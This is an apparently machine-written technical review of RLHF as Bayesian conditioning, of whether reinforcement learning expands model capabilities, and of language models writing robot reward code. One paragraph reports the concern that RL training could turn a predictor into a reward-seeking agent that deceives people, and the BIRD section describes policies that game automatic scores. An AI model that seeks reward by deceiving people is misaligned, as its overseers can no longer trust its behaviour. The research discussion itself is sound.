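On the Bayesian picture, a model trained with RLHF still predicts text as the base model did, but under a condition, such as that the text is helpful. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider it plausible but uncertain that this picture describes the models RLHF produces.

One doubt Hubinger and colleagues raise is about the penalty. Training often stops once the model has moved a certain distance, whether or not it has reached the optimum, and the mathematical result does not cover this. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained with an explicit penalty earned higher scores from the reward model than one stopped early at the same distance, but was no better in true quality. They take this as a sign that the choice between the two may not matter much in practice.

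A more serious problem is that a reward may not correspond to one clear condition. If people reward a model for beautiful images, it could learn to make images that are beautiful or images that suit these particular raters' tastes. Models with either goal can earn the same reward in training and then behave differently elsewhere. In the counting argument, the labels have not provided enough bits to separate the two goals, so the prior and the training process determine which one the model learns.

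Hubinger and colleagues also worry that reinforcement learning could turn a predictor into an agent that seeks reward, possibly by deceiving people. A base model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own actions. Mixing in more pretraining or using a KL penalty might make this less likely. They don't show this change in an experiment, but if it happened, the starting model's probabilities would be a poor guide to the trained model's behaviour.

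There is better evidence that trained models lose variety. They often settle on one rewarded way of answering and neglect others that are just as good, whereas the ideal update keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside (2026)* traces this loss to the start of a solution. At one point in training, a model could still carry out one type of correct solution but had mostly stopped starting it. It completed that type in only 1.8% of unaided attempts, but in 21.2% when the researchers supplied the opening.

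### Reaching beyond the starting model

When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. It should therefore never reduce pass@k, the chance of finding a correct answer in $k$ attempts. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers instead of a person.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after such training, in most cases with more than a thousand attempts per question. Out of 3,404 questions, one trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the starting model had. On a task about counting legs, training raised success on a single attempt from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model 30%. Training therefore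 made common successes more reliable but some rare ones harder to find, which is worse than the ideal update.

Smaller tests also suggest that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning? (2026)*, a model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the original model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning (2026)* cites work in which starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why (2026)*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. However, they had not tested recipes designed for long training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 more steps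 after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Agents that use tools show more sign of expansion. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved ten of the 200 search questions that it could not solve before training, and failed two that it previously could. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems outside its training, it gained three and lost three. *KARL* (2026) reports that another search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen.

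None of this shows that training reached answers with zero prior probability. If a model fails $n$ times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 17% after 16 failures and 4.6% after 64. Zhai and colleagues found that training shifted their agent towards strategies the base model already had.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so feedback on one question can help with another. *Don't Peek at the Answer (2026)* follows 3,795 questions on which a model's first eight attempts all failed. The model solved about 65% of them at some point during training. It could probably have solved some of these without training if given more attempts, since eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, but feedback on other questions may account for the rest.

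The clearest evidence comes from models whose pretraining the researchers controlled. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, where the original success rate was close to zero. The researchers also varied the share of pretraining data that described problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that setting when the share was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded even on the hardest problems when it was 1%.

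So feedback can work when the prior makes the right answer unlikely, but not when that answer is too rare to find and reinforce. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards? (2026)* proves a similar result for a simplified model. If the starting model chooses the correct step too rarely, training can reinforce a wrong procedure that sometimes gives the right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* argues that a suitable order of training problems can overcome the lack of signal on questions the model never solves.

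A model that predicts text better is not always a better starting point. In a path-finding experiment in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), the model's predictions improved throughout pretraining, but during the second half it became less likely to produce good answers to the rarer type of problem. A developer could also use feedback to change the prior itself. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) labelled pretraining text with scores for how well it matched human preferences, and found that using feedback from the start tended to work better than adding it only during fine-tuning.

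## What do human preferences add when a language model writes the reward?

A language model can write reward code that trains a robot before anyone has judged a video, so researchers can compare the code it writes without feedback to the code it writes after feedback. Yu and colleagues made this comparison for ICPL.

### How the loop works

One run of ICPL has five rounds. In each round, GPT-4 writes six reward programs, a separate robot trains on each, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos.

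GPT-4's next prompt contains the two programs behind those videos, labelled as a good and a bad example, and an instruction to build on the good one. It also contains a lot of information that no person supplied. It lists how each reward component, such as speed or posture, changed during training, both for these two programs and for the winners of earlier rounds. It also includes a second language model's description of how each winner differed from the one before. After the last round, the person picks the best of the five winners.

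Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. The final choice among the winners takes four more, for a total of 49. These comparisons carry less information than 49 independent answers could, because there are only 30 ways to choose a best and a worst video from six. Each round therefore provides at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, and the whole run at most about 27. So the person mostly selects among programs that GPT-4 writes.

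One run on the humanoid task shows this division of labour. The winning program of the first round already rewarded speed and smooth movement, and the robot trained with it scored 5.80. Over the next three rounds, GPT-4 mostly changed numbers, raising the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.8 and adjusting the penalties, which took the score to 8.13. In the fifth round it added a reward for staying upright, and the score reached 8.23. So GPT-4 included most of the right terms from the start, and the later rounds mainly improved the balance between them.

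### What GPT-4 achieved without feedback

That run had no human judge because Yu and colleagues simulated human feedback in their main experiments. They labelled the program with the highest true task score as best and the one with the lowest as worst. GPT-4 received these labels but not the scores. In the open-loop ablation, GPT-4 wrote the same number of programs from the initial prompt alone.

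| Task | PrefPPO, 49 comparisons | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | GPT-4 open-loop | ICPL, simulated preferences | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (run fast) | 0.74 | 5.99 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid (run fast) | 0.46 | 3.67 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand (turn an object) | 0.07 | 0.26 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand (turn an object) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
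| Franka (open a cabinet) | 0.004 | 0.045 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Quadcopter (hover at a point) | −1.07 | −1.19 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Anymal (follow commands) | −1.86 | −1.34 | −0.016 | −0.007 | not tested |

Higher scores are better, and the last two tasks have a maximum of zero. The table omits the pole and ball tasks, where every method reached the maximum.

Without any feedback on its reward programs, GPT-4 beat both learners trained from scratch on all seven tasks in the table. Simulated preferences then raised its score by 40% on ShadowHand, 29% on Ant, 11% on Humanoid and 5% on AllegroHand. They added nothing on Franka, where the programs written without feedback already opened the cabinet almost every time. The quadcopter and Anymal also had little room to improve.

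We can ask how much of ICPL's advantage over an older learner was already present in the open-loop runs:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{open-loop} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ICPL} - \text{baseline}}$$

On Ant, the share is $(9.35 - 0.74)/(12.04 - 0.74)$, or about 76%, with PrefPPO as the baseline and 56% with PEBBLE. When PEBBLE got 1,500 comparisons, its score rose to 9.36, which brings the share to about zero. GPT-4's programs are the same in all three calculations, so the share depends heavily on the baseline. On ShadowHand, it is about 71% with either 49-comparison baseline, but only because both learners failed almost completely.

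Even a stable share would not measure what fraction of the result the prior caused. Besides lacking a language model, PrefPPO and PEBBLE fit a neural network to the comparisons instead of writing a program. PrefPPO also used much less computing, taking 1.9 hours on Humanoid compared with 16.4 for ICPL. The scores also don't measure skill on an even scale, since going from 9 to 12 may be harder than going from 0 to 9.

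On Ant, PEBBLE needed about 1,500 preference comparisons to match GPT-4's open-loop score. For this learner, the prior therefore substituted for roughly that many comparisons, though the open-loop winner was selected using the true task score. Simulated feedback added a further 2.69 points.

### Which part of the feedback helped?

The open-loop ablation removed the preferences, the training records and the history of earlier programs, so the 2.69 points are the combined effect of removing all three. To isolate the effect of the preferences, the experiment would need a condition in which GPT-4 still gets training records, but for randomly chosen programs.

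Yu and colleagues tested versions of ICPL that kept the preferences and removed other parts of the prompt. Removing the records from earlier rounds lowered the score from 12.04 to 10.50 on Ant and from 13.23 to 10.77 on ShadowHand. When they also removed the descriptions of changes and the bad examples, the scores rose to 11.97 and 13.66. There is no obvious reason why removing more information should help, so these differences are probably mostly noise rather than evidence that the records produced more than half of the apparent benefit of feedback.

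The paper reports that open-loop generation performed worst, but its results contradict this on four tasks. On Anymal, the version without earlier training records scored −0.387, against −0.016 for open-loop. A version that showed GPT-4 only the good examples opened the cabinet about half as often as open-loop and scored slightly lower on Humanoid. On AllegroHand, the version without either the records or the descriptions of changes scored just below open-loop. Feedback usually helped, but it could also lead GPT-4 to write worse programs than it wrote without any.

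An earlier system gives better evidence that training records matter. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 16 reward programs per round for five rounds, and chose each round's winner by its true task score. No person took part in the main experiments. GPT-4 received the score and a record of how each reward component had changed during training. When the researchers gave it only the score, average performance on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell further for robots with many moving parts. The record can show why a program did well or badly, for example that one component never changed and so taught the robot nothing.

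Ma, Liang and colleagues also tested whether revision was necessary. They sampled 32 programs from the first prompt and compared the best with the result of two rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on both of their sets of tasks. However, the comparison covered only 32 programs per method, while a full run used 80.

Yu and colleagues reran Eureka with six programs per round, the same number as ICPL. Eureka scored 10.86 on Ant and 11.53 on ShadowHand, slightly below ICPL on both, even though it gave GPT-4 the true scores. Telling GPT-4 which programs were best and worst therefore appears to have been about as useful as giving it exact scores, which is encouraging for tasks that people can judge but not measure.

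### Five experiments and a lot of luck

Each of ICPL's scores is the best of five experiments, and the experiments varied a lot. On Ant, the best open-loop and ICPL results differed by 2.69 points, and the standard deviations were 2.35 for open-loop and 1.69 for ICPL. On Humanoid, the difference was 0.92, and the standard deviations were 1.63 and 0.93. On AllegroHand, the difference of 1.15 was much smaller than the open-loop standard deviation of 7.91.

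Reporting the best result favours the method with more variation, which here is usually open-loop. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the Ant scores were normally distributed, a typical open-loop experiment would have scored about 6.6 and a typical ICPL experiment about 10.1. Feedback would then have added about 3.5 points to a typical experiment, more than the published figures suggest. This rough estimate uses only five experiments per method and could easily be wrong by two points or more, but it suggests that feedback helps people get good results more reliably, as well as raising their best result.

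The published scores also come from simulated preferences that always identify the best and worst programs correctly, which a person watching videos can't do.

### Real people as judges

Five volunteers with no experience of these tasks replaced the simulated judge. Yu and colleagues left out the pole, ball and cabinet tasks because GPT-4 solved them without feedback. They also left out Anymal, because people can't tell from a video whether a robot dog is following randomly chosen speed commands. These choices were sensible, since each experiment took two to three days. But the human results cover only tasks where feedback could help, so they would overstate its average benefit across the whole benchmark.

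Real preferences gave about two-thirds of the simulated gain on Ant and one-third on ShadowHand. On Humanoid, the score of 8.39 was only 0.08 above open-loop. One Humanoid run that the paper describes in detail shows how a reasonable judge can make mistakes. The six robots in the first round had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer rejected the two that mostly spun around and correctly judged two others to be slow. But the two fastest robots ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. The choices in later rounds scored 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98, so the run improved despite another mistake in the fourth round.

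These results are hard to compare with the open-loop scores for two reasons. The human experiments used GPT-4o, while the open-loop scores came from an older version of GPT-4. If GPT-4o wrote better rewards, some of the apparent human contribution is due to the model. On the other hand, the human experiments recorded the score of the video the volunteer chose, whereas the open-loop experiments recorded the highest true score, so a volunteer who produced an excellent robot but overlooked it got no credit for it. The published figures don't show which bias was larger.

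### Jumping like a person

For most of these tasks, a formula already measured success, so human judgement was not really needed. Yu and colleagues therefore added a task without a good formula, which was to make a simulated humanoid jump like a real human. Most of GPT-4's rewards led to what they call a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raised one leg and then pushed off with the other. This gets the robot off the ground, so a simple measure of height would count it as a success.

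In the first round, the volunteer passed over the robots that did leg-lift jumps and chose one that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both knees and lowered its upper body before jumping. The volunteer had seen promise in an attempt that a score based on height would have rejected. According to Yu and colleagues, the leg-lift jumps improved little in later rounds.

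For comparison, the researchers ran five open-loop experiments with 36 programs each, and a volunteer picked the best video. Twenty other volunteers then watched that video and one from ICPL, in random order, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If viewers were equally likely to prefer either video, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time.

However, all 20 people judged the same pair of videos. Their votes show that one robot jumped more convincingly than the other, but not how often ICPL would win if both systems ran again. Even if the systems were equally good, one video in a pair would often look clearly better, and most viewers would agree on which. Twenty pairs of videos from separate runs, each judged by one viewer, would give a better comparison of the systems than one pair judged by 20 viewers.

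The jump is nevertheless the best evidence in the paper that people can steer the model. GPT-4 tended strongly towards one kind of jump, and the best of the 180 open-loop programs it wrote still lost. More attempts would probably not have closed the gap quickly, although a prompt asking for a two-legged jump with bent knees might have.

### Comments as well as choices

People can also tell the model what to change, which provides far more information than choosing between videos. Ma, Liang and colleagues tried this with a running humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, then received a person's comments in everyday language instead of the automatic training record. Twenty students compared videos of the resulting robot and the best robot from the ordinary Eureka system. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, which ran a bit more slowly but had a safer, more stable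 gait.

This comparison again used one pair of videos, and the robots had different goals, because the ordinary system optimised speed alone while the person had asked for a better gait. The result shows that people can add a goal that the score leaves out. Several rounds of comments may not have been necessary, though, because the researchers did not test a first prompt that asked for a safe and stable run.

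*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, testing two search methods, each with human and automated feedback. The first method, also called REvolve, keeps a population of reward programs, and GPT-4 modifies single programs or combines parts of two. In each generation, ten people judged 20 pairs of videos each and ticked boxes to indicate what was good or needed improvement. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which determined the programs that survived, and added the ticked boxes to GPT-4's prompt as text. In the automated version, a hand-written formula and training records replaced the people. The researchers also ran the second method, Eureka, with both kinds of feedback.

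A new group of people compared the best robot or car from each version, with these Elo ratings:

| Task | Eureka, automated | Eureka, human | REvolve, automated | REvolve, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1411 | 1499 | 1529 | 1575 |
| Humanoid running | 1434 | 1557 | 1514 | 1586 |
| Opening a door by hand | 1443 | 1522 | 1524 | 1594 |

Human feedback raised the Elo rating in all six comparisons, by 46 to 123 points. Under the Elo formula, viewers would prefer the version with human feedback 57% to 67% of the time. Switching from Eureka to REvolve raised ratings by almost as much, an average of about 76 points versus 80 for human feedback. Human feedback also added less to REvolve than to Eureka on every task, so a better search method may have partly substituted for human feedback.

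Every version had some feedback, so these differences measure what people add beyond an automatic score. Hazra and colleagues found that the human versions also did better on the hand-written formula, even though the automated versions were optimising that formula directly. People must therefore have helped GPT-4 find better programs, as well as preferring a different style. The boxes they ticked plausibly explain this, since on two of the tasks the formula offered little more than a speed or the time taken to succeed. But the evidence is thin, because training was so demanding that the researchers used only two random seeds.

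### What later models have changed

ICPL, Eureka and REvolve all used versions of GPT-4 that are now several generations old. Their scores measure what people added to those models. In newer systems, models already do some of the work that people did.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, trained cars to win races in a video game while driving fairly. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared the resulting drivers using video and driving data. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 79% of the time. A person only had to comment on the winner of each round. *CoRe* (2026) also uses a model that understands video to supply the preferences. So by 2025, a model could pick the better video, the job ICPL gave to people, almost as well as people could.

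The comments were harder to replace. With human comments, all ten runs of the Gran Turismo system produced a driver that met the limits on collisions and leaving the track. When a language model wrote the comments, only three did. A version that trained just one reward per round, leaving nothing to choose between, still succeeded in eight of ten runs with human comments. However, one of the runs without human comments produced a driver that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman driver whose reward experts had designed by hand. All the human comments came from one of the researchers, who may have given better advice than an ordinary user.

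The same experiment supports the idea that feedback mostly helps to balance reward components the model already knows. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted only the weights in the generated reward programs, the programs became almost perfectly correlated with the best one. GPT-4o had repeatedly written much the same reward with different weights.

Revision can still be hard with a newer language model. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with Qwen3-Max and reported average results instead of the best. Eureka opened the cabinet only 38% of the time. With the same language model, their own search method, which keeps the best programs from all earlier rounds and gives the model different roles, opened it every time. It also raised the average score on ShadowHand from 4.93 to 8.96. The task score guided the search, so nobody watched any videos. Where such a score exists,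 improving the search can bring large gains without any human labels.

Stronger models can also express their prior in ways other than reward code. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra design a movement for the robot to imitate, train the robot, inspect the result in simulation, and revise the movement, the reward or both. They tested this on 19 tasks with four robots, and 57 people rated the videos. Revising only the reward, as Eureka does, earned an average rating of 2.10. Designing a movement once and never changing it earned 3.60, and revising it earned 3.97. Most of the improvement over the Eureka-style method therefore came without revising the movement. Revision helped on three of the robots and made almost no difference on the fourth, an ostrich. People judged only the finished robots, so these ratings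 don't show how much human comments during training would add to a model this strong.

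## Does revising a reward beat better prompts and more samples?

Human judges limit how many reward searches a research team can run. Automated feedback, such as training statistics and task scores, needs only computing time, so researchers can repeat a search many times and add more controls. Results from these automated searches apply to human feedback only by analogy, because a person watching a robot may notice things that a score doesn't measure. But they give the best-controlled evidence on whether a language model improves a reward by revising it, or whether a better first prompt or a few more attempts would do as well.

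### A large gain that shrinks under control

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward code for agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor requires similar steps in a corridor that is harder to navigate. The agent normally earns a reward only for finishing, so it rarely gets one to learn from. Haiku's code adds bonuses for steps along the way, such as picking up the key.

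In the revision procedure, an agent trains briefly on the first reward program. Haiku then receives the program, the agent's success rate and average reward, and a fixed list of common mistakes. If the numbers fit a known problem, the prompt also includes an automatic warning. For example, a high average reward with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. After up to three revisions, a new agent trains on the final program.

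| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No reward code | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with metrics and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with metrics, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Full revision beat a single attempt by 39 points on DoorKey-8×8 and by 55 on KeyCorridor. However, the prompt for the single attempt did not include the list of mistakes, so the two methods differed in their instructions as well as in feedback.

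Only the metrics and warnings are feedback, because the list's text stays the same whatever the model has written. On KeyCorridor, revision with metrics alone did no better than a single attempt. Adding the list raised success by 59 points, and adding the warnings raised it by another 16 (95% confidence interval −14 to 47). Most of the gain therefore depended on general advice that the researchers could have put in the first prompt.

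On DoorKey-8×8, the 10-point gap between the versions with and without warnings comes from one run. Without warnings, one of the ten runs reached only 1% success, while the other nine averaged about 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that warnings may rescue such runs, but one failure in ten is weak evidence.

The KeyCorridor result also looks lucky. In five smaller reruns of the full procedure at its default settings, average success ranged from 35% to 71%, well below the original 86.7%. In one of these reruns, removing the warning about collecting bonuses raised success from 71% to 100%. With only three runs per version, the increase could be chance, but false alarms may also have led Haiku to damage rewards that were working.

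### Giving both versions the same prompt

Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter test that also gave the single attempt a full description of the programming interface and advice on avoiding common mistakes. The revised version started from the same program and seed. They repeated the test with three language models, using ten seeds for each combination of model and task.

| Model and task | One attempt | After revision | Difference in points (95% interval) |
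|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

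With the better prompt, Haiku's single attempts scored about 21 points higher on both tasks, although chance could produce differences of this size. The stronger models did better still on their first attempt, so revision had less to improve. On DoorKey-8×8, DeepSeek's prior was already good enough to solve the task.

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Opus 5 on KeyCorridor shows how a real effect could still miss significance. Revision improved the four of its ten runs that had room to improve and left the other six unchanged, because their first programs already worked almost perfectly. If revision were equally likely to help or hurt, all four changes would still go in the same direction one time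 in eight. The test therefore couldn't have given a p-value below 0.125, however large the four improvements were.

The six differences average about 8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 18 if we treat the six results as independent. Even with only ten noisy seeds per row, these results make an average gain of 39 or 55 points very unlikely once the prompts match. But they can't distinguish a gain of 10 points, which would often be worth the effort, from no gain.

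### Drawing more samples instead

A researcher can also use the extra attempts to write several independent programs and keep the best. Wang and colleagues tested this method with three programs and the same total number of training episodes as revision. It reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 97.6% for revision, and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, compared with 86.7%. Both methods reached 24.3% on UnlockPickup. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

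The DoorKey-8×8 result is almost exactly what repeated sampling predicts. If each program has a 58.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 93%. Selecting the best program still required automated scores, but Haiku did not need to learn anything from them.

Another control combined selection with simple revision. Haiku wrote two programs, received the better one with its metrics but no warnings, and wrote two revisions. The best of the four programs went on to full training. This procedure scored 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while the version with warnings scored 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of model calls and training episodes. The differences could be chance, but they give no reason to prefer the more elaborate feedback.

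A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs many reward-design methods in a shared framework. The researchers had Eureka write a fixed number of reward programs but varied the number of rounds. For example, Eureka could write 80 programs in one round without feedback, or write eight in each of ten rounds and revise after each. The test covered ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, and the best program's score was its highest task success during training.

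With a total of 80 programs, one round and ten rounds both finished within about one percentage point of five rounds of 16. This comparison is close to an ideal open-loop ablation, and it showed almost no average benefit from feedback to the generator. But many of the ten tasks were easy enough for every arrangement to solve. On three tasks with more room to improve, one round and ten rounds again gave similar averages, but the intervals were wide enough to include a difference of several points.

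Revision looked more useful with only 16 programs. Seven of the ten tasks showed no clear effect, but a single round did worst on opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. This fits Eureka's test with 32 programs, in which two rounds beat one. Feedback may therefore help most when a task is hard and attempts are scarce, and extra samples can partly replace it. That would matter for human feedback, since people can judge far fewer attempts than can be scored automatically.

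### Which changes to the loop help?

The BIRD researchers also compared six published methods on up to 21 robot tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write every reward. Five of the methods generated eight reward programs in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies. Of these, REvolve, which used task scores instead of its human judges, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the others consistently beat the rest. The sixth method, CARD, revises one reward at a time and trained only four policies per search. It did worse, but by less than one might expect given that it trained a tenth as many policies.

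Later rounds brought smaller gains for all of these methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes this to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights, as in the ICPL run on the humanoid. If the first round's rewards already include the right terms, later rounds may have little left to improve.

To see which design choices matter, the researchers switched on 30 of them one at a time in Eureka, CARD and RDA, a method in which a model that understands images judges the robot. They used nine tasks and five seeds for each combination. Only four choices clearly helped:

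| Choice | Connection to feedback |
|---|---|
| Include four turns of history in the prompt | Gives the model more of its earlier attempts and their results |
| Summarise the feedback | Changes the form of the feedback |
| Rank rewards by task success | Changes the signal that selects the winner |
| Keep the policy from the point in training where it earned most under its own reward | None, since it needs no outside judgement |

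So three of the four results concern feedback. They show that the form of feedback and how it is used can matter, but they don't measure what feedback adds in total, because the methods already had some feedback before the change. With 30 choices and 95% intervals, we would also expect about one of the listed results to occur by chance.

Separate feedback on each reward component showed no clear benefit. This is surprising because Eureka's performance fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4 received only the total score. The tasks and algorithms were different, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the stronger language model. Opus 5 may be able to balance reward components without seeing how each one changed during training.

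Combining several small improvements can still help. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, the researchers combined five changes to RDA into a new method. That method and a variant that ranks rewards by a standard score took the top two places over all 21 tasks, and also over just the tasks not used for development.

### High scores and unnatural movement

All of these comparisons depend on automatic scores, which can reward the wrong behaviour. Two of the BIRD researchers therefore rated 257 videos of trained robots for whether they completed the task and, in most cases, whether they did so naturally. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's standard reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also hand-wrote two simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned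 similar rewards. In an itch-scratching task, a robot with a good score pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Naturalness tended to rise with the score across all the tasks where raters judged it, with a rank correlation of 0.47 overall and 0.71 on the robot-arm tasks. The mismatch between score and naturalness was worst where the score measured progress but not the manner of moving. Most people would probably agree that hopping backwards doesn't count as walking, but two raters, both authors of the paper, are too few to measure how common the mismatch is.

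Revising a reward against a score is only partly analogous to revising it with human feedback. If a robot scores well while flailing its arms, more rounds of scoring cannot show the model that the flailing is unwanted, but a person's feedback can, as it did in ICPL's jumping task. Small gains from revising against a score are therefore weak evidence about human feedback on goals that the score leaves out.

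### Learning from a longer record

Two recent papers report larger gains from systems that keep more evidence from earlier attempts. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks that specify how a robot should move, such as making a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab or canter like a horse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro watched videos and described what was wrong with the movement. ROOT stores every reward program, its results and these descriptions in a tree, so the language model can return to an earlier partial success and try a different change.

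Sadikoglu and colleagues tested what this record adds on three of the tasks by measuring how closely the robot's footfalls matched the requested gait.

| Version | Crab crawl | Spider creep | Canter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% |
| Without history | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Without history or video feedback | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

These effects are much larger than those in the matched tests on MiniGrid or the robot arm. One plausible reason is that the prior is less useful here. A language model may correctly describe a canter as having three beats but still need many attempts to write a reward that produces one. Information that an earlier reward got the legs partly coordinated could then prevent many failed attempts.

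The evidence is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. The error bars come from testing one selected policy three times, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the whole search were run again. The full system did better on all three tasks, but that would happen one time in eight if each comparison were a coin flip. The final choice of policy also relies on descriptions of its behaviour, so removing video feedback may have made it harder to pick the best policy as well as to write better rewards. The experiments did not include a version that drew the same number of independent programs and used the videos only to choose among them.

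ROOT's advantage over other systems is also hard to attribute to its record of experiments, because the systems trained different numbers of candidates. ROOT's lead was modest, with human raters preferring its robots in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable reward components instead of a tree. The system adds, repairs or deletes individual components and returns to the previous pool if a round goes badly. In tests on 17 tasks, its average score was 25.2% higher than the best competing system's on a group of mostly locomotion tasks and 6.6% higher on the ten manipulation tasks, though it scored highest on only two of those ten.

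Part of MLREF's advantage over Eureka may come from restarting, which gives a search more chances to start well. Liu and colleagues ran MLREF three times on each task and kept the best result, whereas Eureka used a similar total number of programs in one run. In an ablation on only three tasks, removing the pool lowered performance to an average of 73% of the full system's. The version without a pool did just as well at opening a bottle and kept 92% of the score on the Ant robot. Most of the average loss came from stacking blocks, where the score fell from 0.31 to 0.09, a drop smaller than the full system's standard deviation of 0.24.

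### Moving the feedback to earlier tasks

Researchers may also be able to collect the evidence before a new task arrives. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 14 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands while varying the weights of the reward components. From the results, they estimated a causal graph, a map of which components affect success and which only look relevant. For example, a language model might reward a hand for lifting a pot quickly, since speed sounds related to lifting, but this can make training unstable.

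For each of six new tasks, a language model received the graph and wrote 16 reward programs at once, with no revision. The average success rate was 85%, similar to that of systems that revised their rewards for up to four rounds. Without the graph, the same model did much worse and almost always failed on some of the harder tasks.

The graph supplied information that the language model lacked. When Yang and colleagues asked the model to guess the graph from the task description, average success fell to 9%. Part of that drop may have come from wrong graphs misleading the model, because the prompt's instructions require it to leave out every component that the graph does not connect to success. A wrong graph could therefore make it omit useful terms that it would otherwise have included.

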